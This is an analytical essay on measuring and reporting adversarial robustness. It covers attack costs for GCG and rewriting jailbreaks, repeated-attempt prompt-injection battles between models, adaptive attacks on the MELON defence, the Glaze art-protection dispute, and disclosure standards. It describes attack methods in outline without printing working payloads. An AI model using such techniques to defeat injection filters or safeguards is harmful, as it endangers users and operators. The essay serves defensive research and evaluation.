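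The absolute compute figures need some caution. Templates reportedly reached 50% on Tulu3-Base with 9.2 TFLOPs, but by the paper's own formula and average text lengths, a single step should take about 36 TFLOPs. One of the reported inputs must therefore be wrong. The gradient figure is too low by a similar factor, so the ratios between attacks are probably sound.

The judge is another weak point because it receives the rewritten request instead of the original. In one of the paper's examples, the rewriting attack began with a request about illegal downloads and drifted to a harmless question about sharing open-source software. The model answered the question, and the judge counted this as a success. The 98% success rate for rewriting may include cases like this.

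### What an attack costs in money

The paper gives no prices, but it does give running times. On a single L40S graphics processor, the gradient attack took 3 to 10 hours to work through 200 requests, depending on the size of the model. Per request, that is

$$\frac{3 \times 3600}{200} = 54 \text{ seconds} \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{10 \times 3600}{200} = 180 \text{ seconds}.$$

Assuming an hour on such a processor costs one dollar, each request costs 1.5 to 5 cents. On Tulu3-DPO, about half the requests succeeded, so each success costs at most 10 cents. The other two attacks took half an hour to an hour for all 200 requests, or 0.25 to 0.5 cents per request.

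Even the most expensive of the three attacks is very cheap. The tenfold difference in cost here is between half a cent and five cents, which is a smaller obstacle than "ten times the cost" makes it sound. Whether a higher cost protects anyone depends on what the attacker stands to gain.

These runs were also short. Each used ten steps of 128 candidates, or 1,280 in total, which is half a percent of the 256,000 in GCG's usual run. If the price rises in proportion, a full run would cost roughly $3 to $10 per request and would probably succeed more often. "Never" in the table means "not within ten steps". Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge that they tried no attacks adapted to a defence. Such attacks would probably have lowered the costs. None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters. The price also excludes the labour of inventing the attack, though that matters little to an attacker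 who downloads it.

### How success grows with the number of attempts

An attacker who fails once can usually try again, and some AI companies now publish success rates for several numbers of attempts. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how much this matters. In each of their 21 scenarios, a defending model has an ordinary job, such as drafting replies to support tickets, and an attacking model controls part of what it reads. The attacker gets up to 15 rounds. It sees the defender's earlier answers and whether they counted as a success, while the defender starts afresh every time. Three models played both roles, for a total of 945 battles. The share of battles the attacker had won by each round was as follows:

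| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini 2.5 Pro defending | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

These models would have appeared almost perfectly secure in a one-round test. The overall rate was still rising when the battles ended, so 11.4% is not an upper limit.

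Estimating an attack's chance of success over many attempts from a test of one attempt can give a figure that is too high or too low. The formula for the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts, $1-(1-p)^n$, assumes that every attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, which may not hold in practice.

CAISI tried five injection tasks 25 times each. The average success rate on one attempt was 57%, so the formula predicts a rate of almost exactly 100% after 25. The actual rate was 80%. The reason is that 57% is an average over very different cases. If case $i$ has its own probability $p_i$, the true rate over $K$ cases is

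$$S_n = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[1-(1-p_i)^n\right] \;\le\; 1-(1-\bar p)^n ,$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the $p_i$. The two sides are equal for $n > 1$ only if all cases are equally easy. At the other extreme, if 57% of cases always succeed and the rest never do, repeating the attack gains nothing and the rate stays at 57%.

In the battles between models, by contrast, attackers succeeded more often than the formula predicts. A first-round success rate of 0.3% implies 4.7% after 15 rounds, less than half the actual rate. Three first-round successes are too few to prove much, but a controlled comparison supports the obvious explanation that the attackers learned from their failures. On three scenarios, attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 battles, while attackers who also had 15 attempts but no memory of earlier ones won none.

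The defender's memory also affects the attacker's success rate. In a separate test, the attacker won 57% of battles against a defender that started afresh each round and 31% against one that remembered the conversation. A result such as "success within 15 attempts" is therefore incomplete unless the author says what each side remembers.

The success rate also depends on which model is attacking. With the same 15 rounds, Claude Opus 4.6 won 17% of its battles as the attacker and GPT-5.4 won 5%. The rule for counting successes had a large effect too. Jain and colleagues mostly checked particular fields of the defender's output. Searching everything the defender wrote raised the number of successes from 108 to 152, partly by including cases where the defender only repeated what the attacker had written.

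The cost of these battles is uncertain because nobody logged the charges. From the surviving records, Jain and colleagues estimate 104 hours of running time and about 110 million tokens, or roughly an hour and a million tokens per success.

Repeated attempts are more predictable when the attacker doesn't learn and only makes random variations of the same attack. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the probabilities $p_i$ follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large numbers of attempts, the share of requests that survive then shrinks as a power of $n$. Someone who has measured the success rate at $n$ attempts can estimate it at a larger number $N$:

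$$S_N \approx 1-(1-S_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

The exponent $\alpha$ comes from fitting the distribution to the number of successes on each request. It is small when many requests have almost no chance of success. For example, if an attack has succeeded on 60% of requests after 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.4, the formula gives 84% after 1,000. In the paper's tests, predictions for 1,000 attempts based on data from 100 were off by less than two percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

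Feng and colleagues also compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini and found that the one with the lower success rate on a single attempt had the higher rate by the fifteenth. A ranking of attacks, or of the defences tested against them, may therefore hold only for one number of attempts. The study's method assumes that attempts on each request are independent, so it can't predict the results of attackers who learn from earlier attempts, like those in the 15-round battles.

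### Curves over perturbation sizes

For image classifiers, the natural curve plots robust accuracy against perturbation size, whereas most leaderboards report accuracy at a single size, such as 8/255. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) draw this curve in *Adversarial Frontiers* using attacks that search for the smallest change that fools the model on each picture. If $d(x)$ is the size of the smallest such change found for picture $x$, the curve's value at $\varepsilon$ is the share of pictures with $d(x) > \varepsilon$, so one run gives the whole curve.

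If two models' curves cross, which model is better depends on the chosen size. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at ten sizes on 20 CIFAR-10 models, and 17 of them moved at least five places in the ranking when the limit was on the total change to the picture, summed over all its pixels. The ranking also depends on the kind of limit. The model that ranked first under a limit on the change to each pixel value ranked thirteenth under a limit on how many values change.

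The study also lets the tester choose the amount of effort. It combines attacks from a pool into ensembles that use 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per picture, counting forward and backward passes. The method starts with an empty ensemble and repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack improves the combined result most per extra query. Scionis and colleagues built the ensembles on 17 models and tested them on 13 others. The number of queries AutoAttack uses, by contrast, depends on the model, because it stops working on a picture once it has fooled the model. It ranged from 192 to 6,691 on those 13 models under the per-pixel limit.

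With 12,000 queries and a limit on the total change, the ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models at the standard size. With the per-pixel limit, which most papers use, they did so on only 5, though the average difference was just 0.2 percentage points.

More queries can only lower a model's curve, because they can only find smaller changes. Scionis and colleagues conclude that if a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an older one's after 12,000, the tester can reject the new defence and skip the remaining 8,000 queries. This is sound as long as the older defence's curve doesn't move, but that curve is also an upper bound, and a new attack could push it below the new defence's curve. The risk is greatest for defences that mask their gradients, because every attack in the pool relies on gradients, so the ensembles can't evaluate these defences accurately.

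### Testing the attack itself

An attack that makes twelve thousand queries can still fail because it searches in the wrong way, and no measure of effort reveals this. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) tests for this directly by altering the defended model so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then checking whether the attack used to evaluate the defence finds it.

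A typical classifier consists of many layers that turn a picture into a list of features, and a last layer that turns the features into a label. For each test picture, the check works like this:

1. Generate random variations of the picture, some well inside the perturbation bound and some exactly on it.
2. Run all of them through the defended model's layers except the last, and collect the features.
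3. Train a new last layer to give one label to the original picture and the inside variations, and another label to those on the bound. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the picture.
4. Run the original attack on this new model.

In the altered model, every variation on the bound is a permitted change that alters the label. An attack that can't find any of these changes is unlikely to measure the real model's robustness accurately. The attack's score is the share of pictures on which it succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95. They also try about as many random changes as the attack does, because the test is too easy to be informative if random guessing does nearly as well.

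A defence with a detector needs two tests, because an attack might pass a single test while ignoring the detector. In one test, the attack must find an adversarial example that the detector misses, and in the other, it must find one that the detector catches. An attack that ignores the detector should struggle with at least one of them.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the check to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 of the evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken most of the 13 defences, but two were still unbroken. For one of these, the original attack scored 0.04, meaning it missed the planted weakness on 96% of pictures, because a mistake in the code let some of the model's internal statistics change during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues corrected the mistake and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack scored 1.0, and the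 defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%. The other defence had a detector that the original attack did not account for. Its robust accuracy fell from 99% to below 12%.

Passing the check is necessary but not sufficient, since two flawed evaluations passed. In one, the attack tried to move the model away from the label it had predicted instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The check can't catch this error because the altered model always starts with the right answer. In the other, random guessing succeeded on more than 75% of pictures, and nobody managed to make the test harder. Models with an unusual last layer also need an adapted version of the check, which Zimmermann and colleagues ask the models' designers to build.

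For four of the 13 defences, the stronger attack that broke the defence also scored below the 0.95 needed to pass, so an even better attack may exist and the lower figure may fall again.

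## Should a defence that stops only cheap attacks be published, and its weakness stated?

Researchers can agree on how much effort an attack takes and still disagree about whether that effort matters. Nasr and colleagues tested whether attackers could break each of twelve defences, whatever the effort. Ehghaghi and colleagues, who drew the risk-compute curves, think defenders should care about exactly this effort, which would make increasing it a proper goal for a defence. If Nasr and colleagues are right, a defence that only makes attacks harder may still be worth having, but nobody should call it secure.

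### Does a higher cost count as security?

Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence may rely on attackers having limited computing power, as most encryption does, but they object when the barrier is too low. In their view, a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day doesn't provide "true complexity-theoretic security". At a dollar an hour per processor, a day on a cluster of 100 costs $2,400, whereas no budget would cover trying every key of a good cipher.

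Still, $2,400 is more than most people would pay to get a forbidden answer out of a chatbot. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that real attackers have limited budgets and choose attacks by their return, so a weakness matters in practice only if exploiting it costs less than the attacker gains. A defender should therefore try to make the cheapest attack expensive enough to deter them, and needn't aim for perfect robustness.

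The two groups disagree less than this suggests, since neither wants to stop weak defences from being published. Nasr and colleagues describe filters as easy to deploy and useful against "some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks", though only as one part of a larger defence. They also encourage researchers to publish their code and make their defences easy for others to attack by hand. The groups differ over what the designers of a weak defence may claim for it, which depends on whether making attacks harder deters attackers.

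### A simple model of deterrence

Suppose an attack costs $C$ and succeeds with probability $p$, and a success is worth $V$ to the attacker. The cost deters an attacker who cares only about profit if

$$C > pV.$$

A full run of GCG, the gradient-based attack, costs up to about $10 per request at the same rate of a dollar an hour. If half the runs succeed, that price deters anyone who values the answer at less than $20, which probably includes most people who are only curious. It doesn't deter fraud, because an injection with a one in a hundred chance of redirecting a $50,000 payment is worth $500 to try.

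Some attackers don't want money. In his essay *Why I attack*, Carlini (2024) explains that he attacks other people's systems mainly for fun and that "a defense is just a puzzle waiting to be solved". For someone like him, a harder defence may be more rewarding to break as well as more work.

#### Reuse

The inequality treats every attack as a separate purchase. But the expensive part of many attacks is finding an input that works, and an attacker who has found one can often use it again. Let $C$ now be the cost of finding the input and $c$ the cost of each use. Over $N$ uses, the cost of discovery is only $C/N$ per use, so deterrence requires

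$$\frac{C}{N} + c > pV.$$

Suppose a prompt injection costs $1,000 to develop and one cent per email to send. If it works on one recipient in a hundred and brings in $50 each time, each email earns 50 cents on average, and the attacker recovers the development cost after about 2,040 emails. A defence that makes the attack a hundred times as expensive to develop raises that number to about 204,000 emails, which a spammer can easily send.

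Attackers also share what they find, so the person who uses an attack may not be the one who did the work of finding it. And the compute-heavy search doesn't have to run on the target model. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised GCG's strings on one open model and tried them on another, Qwen3-8B, which stood in for a closed commercial system. The strings worked on 15% of requests. The paper names two different models as the source of the strings, one sixteen times the size of the other, so it is hard to say how much compute an attacker would save.

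A defender can resist reuse by raising the cost of each use or by keeping the number of uses small. Suspending accounts that send suspicious material, for instance, raises the cost. If every email in the example cost more than 50 cents, the attacker could not profit, however many were sent. Blocking an injection as soon as somebody reports it, or configuring the defence differently for each customer, limits the number of uses. A filter that only makes the first working input harder to find neither raises the cost of each use nor limits how often that input can be reused.

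#### Falling prices

A barrier also wears away as attacks get cheaper. If a defence multiplies the attacker's cost by $B$, and the cost then falls by a factor of $g$ every year, the attack is back to its original price after

$$t = \frac{\ln B}{\ln g} \text{ years}.$$

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a September 2026 article from the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. They measured mathematics, science and games of skill, so the cost of attacks may not follow the same trend. If it does, a defence that makes attacks 100 times more expensive would lose that advantage in about 1.8 years.

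The answer depends heavily on how fast AI prices fall. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score and more slowly two years later. They also estimate that the price of AI falls six times as fast as the price of computing, which implies that computing gets only about 1.5 times cheaper a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other researchers' estimates of the yearly fall, which range from 3.23-fold on a set of competition mathematics problems to 1,000-fold for the price of tokens at some levels of performance.

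| Yearly fall in the cost of attacks, if it matched | Factor | Life of a 100-fold barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Token prices, highest estimate | 1,000 | 8 months |
| Benchmark scores, when first reached | 75 | 1.1 years |
| Benchmark scores, average | 13 | 1.8 years |
| Benchmark scores, two years later | 4.7 | 3.0 years |
| Competition mathematics | 3.23 | 3.9 years |
| Computing | 1.5 | 11 years |

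Different attacks probably belong in different rows. GCG performs a set number of operations on the target model, so without a better algorithm it gets cheaper only as computing does. An attack that uses a language model to invent new wordings also benefits as models become cheaper and more capable. The calculation assumes that the defender changes nothing for years, although defenders can use the same cheaper models. It also leaves out new attack methods, which can suddenly make a defence ineffective.

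### Are there too few defences?

If a defence that only makes attacks harder is likely to fail within a few years, researchers might reasonably spend their time on something else. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) argues that researchers already neglect defences. Zhang classified the works cited by 16 surveys of parts of AI security and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. In another 15 surveys, the ratio averaged 2.15 to 1.

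Zhang blames the way researchers judge the two kinds of work. A paper on an attack succeeds if the attack breaks one version of one model under favourable conditions. Readers expect a defence to work for many models and against attackers who adapt to it, without making the system slower or less useful. A new attack also makes a clear story, whereas a defence may look like a temporary repair, and a later paper can always overturn it.

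The counts are weaker evidence than the argument. Of the 16 papers, the one with the highest ratio cites 34 attacks for every defence, but its subject is a type of attack, so this is unsurprising. The shortage of defences also varies by field. Of the cited attacks and defences, computer security conferences published about twice as many attacks as defences, but the main machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, published slightly more defences. Zhang counts tools that hide people's faces from recognition systems as attacks, although their users would presumably call them protection. Zhang also notes that companies often keep their own defences private, so we can't tell from published papers how much defensive work there is.

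Even so, the double standard matters for weak defences, because if reviewers reward only defences that seem to stop everything, designers have a reason to test only against weak attacks. A designer who could publish the claim "this stops existing tools run unchanged" would have less to lose from a stronger test. Other researchers can also learn from a defence that fails. For example, two of Meta-SecAlign's designers went on to help build its much stronger successors.

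Publishing a defence does harm when people rely on it for more than it can do. A weak filter may be well worth installing as an extra precaution, but it is dangerous if a company trusts it to stop injections and therefore gives its AI agent access to customers' accounts.

### Does it help to keep the weakness secret?

The best argument for secrecy is that attackers respond to what they believe about a defence. In the deterrence model, an attacker has to guess how much effort an attack will take and how likely it is to succeed. A filter with an inflated reputation therefore deters some people who would have beaten it if they had tried. Stating the filter's weakness removes this effect and may also suggest where to look. Keeping quiet also gives the developer time to fix the weakness.

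Carlini has kept security flaws secret himself. As a student at Berkeley, he found a flaw in the university's enrolment system that would have let him change other students' records. Everyone who had built the system had left, students couldn't choose a different one, and no other university was likely to adopt it. Announcing the flaw would have helped only attackers, so he said nothing for four years. Later, he and his colleagues found a way to extract training data from ChatGPT and gave OpenAI 90 days to fix it before they published.

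Keeping a flaw secret protects people only until someone else finds it. Carlini and his colleagues also found a way to copy part of a commercial language model through its public interface. They told OpenAI and waited for a fix before publishing. Another group, working independently, published the same attack a week later.

Carlini's rule is that the easier a flaw is to repair, the more time the finder should give the developer. If nobody can repair it, he would publish at once, since every day of delay lets more people rely on something broken. He makes a partial exception for new classes of flaw. Developers can fix the examples he has found, but he publishes afterwards so that others don't make the same mistake.

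#### Kerckhoffs's principle

The classic argument against secrecy is Kerckhoffs's principle that a system's security shouldn't depend on keeping its design secret. Designs leak through former employees, published papers and the products themselves. Auguste Kerckhoffs stated the principle in 1883 for military ciphers, because an army can change a stolen key in minutes but can't quickly replace a system that thousands of soldiers use. The principle still allows a designer to keep the design private.

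MELON, one of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked, provides a rare measurement of how much such a secret helps. It protects an AI agent by running the model twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by an unrelated request to summarise what the agent's tools returned. If the model takes the same action both times, the tools' output probably prompted it rather than the user, so MELON reports an injection. An attacker who doesn't know about the second run shouldn't be able to prepare for it.

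On Llama-3.3-70B, Nasr and colleagues succeeded in 76% of cases with a search that had no information about MELON. It happened to find injections that worked only when the user's real request was present. When they gave the search full details of the method, it produced injections that behave differently in the two runs and succeeded in 95% of cases, so secrecy had prevented success in about one case in five.

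Kerckhoffs's advice couldn't have saved MELON, even if its designers had published the method and chosen a new secret request at random for every run. An attacker who knew nothing about the defence still succeeded three times out of four, and that is roughly the best result the designers could have hoped for. The attacker's search did use the results of its earlier attempts, which an operator might be able to hide, so an attacker with no feedback would probably do worse.

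Disclosure also helps users, who can't adjust how much they trust a defence if they don't know its limits. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that people could misuse their automated attacks, but they consider withholding them more dangerous, because developers would keep deploying defences that only appear to work.

### The case of Glaze

Glaze is probably the best-known defence to have provoked this argument in public. Someone who wants to copy a living artist's style can train an image generator on a few of the artist's pictures from the internet. Ben Zhao's group at the University of Chicago released Glaze in March 2023 to prevent this. The artist runs each picture through Glaze before posting it, and Glaze makes small changes meant to keep a generator from learning the artist's style. By 2024, people had downloaded it more than a million times.

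Glaze works like an adversarial example with the roles reversed, since here the defender alters the picture and the attacker owns the model. Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, describe the calculation. Glaze first makes a copy of the artwork $x$ in a very different style $T$, written $\Omega(x,T)$. It then looks for a change $\delta$ to the original that minimises

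$$\lVert E(x+\delta) - E(\Omega(x,T)) \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x+\delta,\,x) < b.$$

Here $E$ is the part of an image generator that converts a picture into internal features, $d$ measures how different two pictures look to a person, and $b$ is the largest difference allowed. A charcoal portrait might still look like charcoal to a person but have the features of an abstract painting, so a model that trains on it learns the wrong style.

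#### What the developers told artists

Glaze's developers state on its website that the tool is "not a permanent solution" and that a future algorithm might expose art that people have already protected. They present it as a way to help artists until laws and regulations catch up. They also warn that it does little for styles that image generators have already learned, such as impressionism, and list the two attacks they know of.

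Elsewhere on the same page, the developers are more confident. They say that cropping, compressing or smoothing a picture, or adding noise to it, doesn't break Glaze. Although they disclose Glaze's general limits, they keep its code private "so as to raise the bar for adaptive attacks".

The first attack on the list, IMPRESS, appeared in late 2023. Shan and colleagues replied that its reported successes were mostly on painters like Monet and Van Gogh, whose styles the generator had already learned. When they tried it on two contemporary artists, the imitations had obvious flaws. They also objected to the automatic score used to judge the imitations, because it would count even a very bad cubist painting as cubist.

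#### The second attack

In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI* (2024), Hönig, Rando and colleagues, including Carlini, tried to answer these objections. They tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, against four methods of removing the protection. The most effective, noisy upscaling, adds random noise to a picture and then runs it through an existing program for enlarging images. An attacker can use it without knowing how Glaze works. The group couldn't get Glaze's code, so they ran their tests with the released Windows program, which was less convenient.

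They judged the results with people rather than an automatic score. For each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary, they trained generators on 18 pictures and had them produce images from ten descriptions. Five paid annotators then compared each image with one from a generator trained on the artist's unprotected work. If the protection had failed completely, annotators would choose the image based on protected art half the time. The results for Glaze were:

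| Test | Share of choices for the image based on protected art |
|---|---|
| Most that Glaze's own evaluation would allow | 10% |
| Ordinary training, with no attempt to remove the protection | 30% |
| Noisy upscaling, median artist | about 40% |
| No protection left | 50% |

The 30% figure may be the most damaging, because it comes from people who weren't attacking Glaze. They had only used a popular training program that differed slightly from the one in Glaze's original tests. Noisy upscaling also worked about equally well on historical artists (42.2% across the tools) and contemporary artists (43.5%), so the main objection to IMPRESS doesn't apply to it.

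Some of the evidence is weaker. The judges were ordinary online workers, because most of the artists the group approached didn't want to join a study of the tools' failings. Shan and colleagues had already argued that such people often can't tell whether an imitation is good. Hönig and colleagues answer that ordinary people buy art too. They also report that a forger who picks the best result from all four methods beats the unprotected baseline, but this comparison favours the forger. If all five images were equally good, the best of the four would beat the baseline 80% of the time by luck. Protection also varied widely between artists, and some kept much more of it than the median suggests, though an artist can't check this.

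#### The reply

Hönig and colleagues sent their results to Glaze's developers before publication. The developers had meanwhile released version 2.0, which also failed against the attack, and they responded with version 2.1. In a public note, they thanked the researchers and confirmed that noisy upscaling had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on 2.0. They also said that it often damaged the pictures, especially faces and textured art, and that the more of Glaze it removes, the more it also removes the style the forger wants to copy.

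The team had first tested its own version of the attack. After the attackers shared their code, the team added an update saying that the original code produced better images than its own version had. It still said that 2.1 protects better than earlier versions, but it published sample images rather than a success rate. It also said that pictures with clear colours and little texture, such as cartoons and anime, are more vulnerable. In 2023, the team had found that IMPRESS did badly on smooth-surfaced paintings. The styles aren't identical, but the two findings suggest that artists can't assume a style that resisted one attack will resist the next.

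The note also describes a "key difference of opinion". The Glaze team takes the paper to mean that nobody should release a protective tool that might fail, and that imperfect protection is worse than none. The team disagrees, and compares Glaze with antivirus programs, firewalls and spam filters, which are valuable even though attackers sometimes get past them. It argues that artists are harmed every day, and that most understand they are in a continuing struggle and will need to update their tools.

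This overstates what Hönig and colleagues wrote. They say that a broken tool may leave artists worse off than if they had been more cautious without it. Whether it does depends on how the artist behaves. Suppose the risk grows in proportion to the number of pictures online, and Glaze stops a share $s$ of forgers. An artist who would post $n$ pictures without Glaze and posts $m$ with it is safer if

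$$m(1-s) < n.$$

If Glaze stops 30% of forgers, an artist gains unless they post over 43% more work because of it. Artists who have to post a portfolio anyway gain from any protection, apart from the time it takes and the slight damage to their pictures. Those who would otherwise have kept their work offline can only lose. Neither side reports how many artists are in each group, or what share of real forgers remove the protection.

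#### Why artists can't protect posted work again

The comparison with antivirus software fails in one respect, because a Glaze update can't protect copies of a picture that other people already have. An antivirus update makes the customer's computer safer from then on. An artist can run a picture through Glaze 2.1 and post it again, but a forger may already have a copy with the old protection, or find one in an internet archive, and can keep it until somebody publishes a way to remove that protection.

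Carlini therefore puts Glaze at the unpatchable end of his scale and compares it with a broken cipher. A better cipher doesn't protect encrypted files that an enemy has already collected. He thought it wrong to delay the paper until the developers had an answer, because more artists would have posted work under the old protection every day. Pictures posted under the old protection can also weaken the protection of new work, because a forger with even a few badly protected pictures can imitate the style more successfully.

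The Glaze team expects artists to "re-glaze their images as needed", which helps against forgers who haven't yet downloaded them. It also gives artists more time, which is useful if the law changes. Shan and colleagues suggest that removing Glaze may already break a US law against circumventing copyright protection. If courts agreed, forgers would face a legal risk each time they removed it, and reusing the same attack wouldn't reduce that risk.

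New attacks have continued to appear. TU Darmstadt's *Light in the darkness* describes LightShed, an attack on Nightshade, another tool from Zhao's group. LightShed recognised pictures protected by Nightshade with 99.98% accuracy and could remove the protection.

### When each position holds

Making attacks harder is a sensible goal when attackers are numerous but not very determined, a single success does little damage, and the defender can see attacks and respond. Spam filtering meets these conditions. The operator watches millions of messages, blocks a successful trick within hours, and loses little when one message gets through. A chatbot that occasionally gives a rude answer is in a similar position, and a filter that stops only copied jailbreaks may be enough.

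The stricter standard of Nasr and colleagues fits cases where one success is worth a lot or an attacker can use the same input on many targets. An AI agent that can move money needs a defence that holds against someone who has read the paper describing it and can afford a day on a computing cluster. If no such defence exists, the operator should limit what the agent can do, because making an attack ten times as expensive won't deter someone who stands to gain a thousand times what it costs.

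Temporary secrecy makes sense if the developer can soon repair the flaw for everyone and users could do nothing with the information in the meantime. A developer can often make such a repair to a filter on its own servers, but not to a model that people have downloaded, because it can't recall the copies, or to a picture on the internet. Users who can still choose whether to expose themselves need to know about the weakness before they decide. The person who found it can tell them how often the attack succeeds and roughly what it costs without releasing the inputs that work.

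## What should a paper and its code repository say?

The designers of a defence usually know its weaknesses before anyone else, and they choose what to tell others about them. A warning helps only the readers who see it, and different readers see different parts of the work. A reviewer may read the whole paper, a researcher in a hurry reads only the abstract, and a developer may see only the page from which she installs the code.

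### The 2019 checklist

In February 2019, Carlini and colleagues published a checklist of the mistakes they had seen most often in tests of image-classifier defences. They included each item because it would have exposed the flaw in some defence that later failed. They call the items "neither necessary nor sufficient", because a useless defence could satisfy all of them and the best-known form of adversarial training, then one of the strongest defences, did not satisfy every item. They therefore ask readers not to use the list to decide whether a test was good enough. But many of the items determine what authors can truthfully write about their results.

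A paper should first state a precise threat model, based on the reason for building the defence. Someone protecting a malware detector may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless, so counting every error would measure the wrong thing. If the paper presents the defence as a security measure, the threat model should resemble some real attacker, according to the checklist. If the defence relies on a secret, the paper should explain why an attacker couldn't work it out by querying the system. For example, adding the same random numbers to every output hides very little, because an attacker can subtract the output they expected from the one they got to find the numbers.

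In their checklist, Carlini and colleagues ask authors to attack the complete defence with adaptive attacks, changing the attack's objective to suit the defence. Running the best existing attacks on their default settings isn't enough, because the attacks' inventors tuned those settings on older defences. Carlini and colleagues also see no justification for studying an attacker who doesn't know that the defence exists. Carlini and Wagner tested such an attacker in 2017, but only to show that even this weak attacker could defeat some defences. They regret not making this reason explicit, and discourage others from citing their paper to justify such a test.

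An attack's settings can change its success rate by an order of magnitude, so authors should report every setting and explain how they chose it. Doing so also shows how far they adapted the attack to the defence. Results from a few different attacks, each carefully tuned, are more informative than results from many nearly identical ones.

A paper that reports how many steps a gradient-based attack ran should also show that the attack converged, meaning that more steps would not help. The simplest test is to double the number of steps and see whether the attack succeeds more often. With a perturbation bound of 8/255, attacks that can see the whole model generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, but against one defence this took a million. Adding "and 200 steps gave the same result" to "the attack ran for 100 steps" gives readers a reason to believe the reported robustness.

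Results at very large perturbations show whether the attack works at all. An attacker who may shift every pixel by half its full range can turn any picture solid grey, and no classifier can do better than guess on the result. If accuracy is still high at that point, the attack is faulty. Carlini and colleagues therefore want the curve of accuracy against perturbation size to continue until the attack succeeds on every picture, even though robustness to changes that large doesn't matter in itself.

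Authors who compare their defence with an earlier one should use the lowest valid robustness figure for the earlier defence. If a paper reported 99% and a later attack reduced this to 80%, they should compare with 80%.

Finally, authors should release their code and trained models. An eight-page paper rarely has room for every detail of a defence, so the code is the definitive description. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner retested the ICLR 2018 defences, they spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. The released model should be the same one the authors tested, and it should come with a one-line command that runs the whole defence on an input.

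For language models, Nasr and colleagues add that designers should spend some time attacking their own defence by hand, and should make it easy for others to do so. They distrust automated judges, the models that decide whether an attack has succeeded, because an attack may fool the judge instead of the target, so they checked all their own attacks by hand. A paper on a language model defence should therefore state who or what judged whether each attack succeeded.

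### What an average commits its author to

Jung and Szyller use the term "defense reliability claim" for a statement of how a defence behaves under a given threat model and test. An author can make one without meaning to by reporting a robustness figure and letting it serve as evidence that the defence is reliable.

Suppose a paper reports 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation bound of 4/255. It claims that the model still classified 90% of the test images correctly under the attacks tried. That is evidence that the defence helps under these conditions, but it doesn't imply that those 90% are safe from other attacks, or that the model's errors are spread randomly. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common labels, so a model that misclassifies every cat and nothing else also scores 90%, even though an attacker who only wants cats misclassified would always succeed.

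Jung and Szyller planted such weak spots by giving 1% of the training pictures a wrong label, choosing pictures that an earlier model could not easily distinguish from that label. For each planted picture that the trained model had learned to mislabel, they searched for a permitted change that would restore the correct label. On a model with standard adversarial training, this search succeeded on 91.10% of those planted pictures, while an ordinary attack succeeded on 36.82% of the pictures the model classified correctly.

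So the average can be respectable even when one group of pictures is very fragile. The experiment doesn't show how common such groups are in ordinary models, because the researchers created this one. A cat labelled as a dog is surrounded by correctly labelled cats, so it isn't surprising that a small change to the picture switches the model's answer back to cat. Still, an author who knows that some group of inputs fails much more often than the rest should report that group's figure next to the average.

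### One claim, rewritten

Consider an invented filter called Gatehouse, which screens emails before an AI assistant reads them. Its developers write: "Gatehouse blocks 98% of prompt injections." This could be an accurate report of what happened in their test. A fuller version, also invented, might read:

> Gatehouse 1.2, at its default threshold, blocked 98% of 500 injections in a public collection. Its developers then attacked it with a search program designed around how the filter works. The program could write one email per case and received the filter's decision after each attempt. Within 600 attempts, it got past the filter and took control of the assistant in 64 of 100 cases, and its success rate was still rising. The tests used a single assistant model in June 2026. Most of the successful emails looked like routine office procedures. Gatehouse also blocked 4% of harmless emails. It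 can reduce copied attacks on assistants that only summarise email, but it should not be the main protection for an assistant that can make payments or delete files.

Each addition prevents a particular misreading:

| Addition | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|
| Version, threshold and assistant model | The figure holds for every release, setting and assistant |
| Threat model | The filter also stops users who try to jailbreak the assistant themselves |
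| Strongest attack tried | An attacker who keeps trying will fail 98% of the time |
| Budget, and whether success was still rising | No attacker can do better than 64% |
| Date | The developers have tested it against the newest attacks |
| Known failures | The failures are bad luck and have nothing in common |
| Harmless emails blocked | The protection costs nothing |
| Intended use | A filter that is good enough for summaries is good enough for payments |

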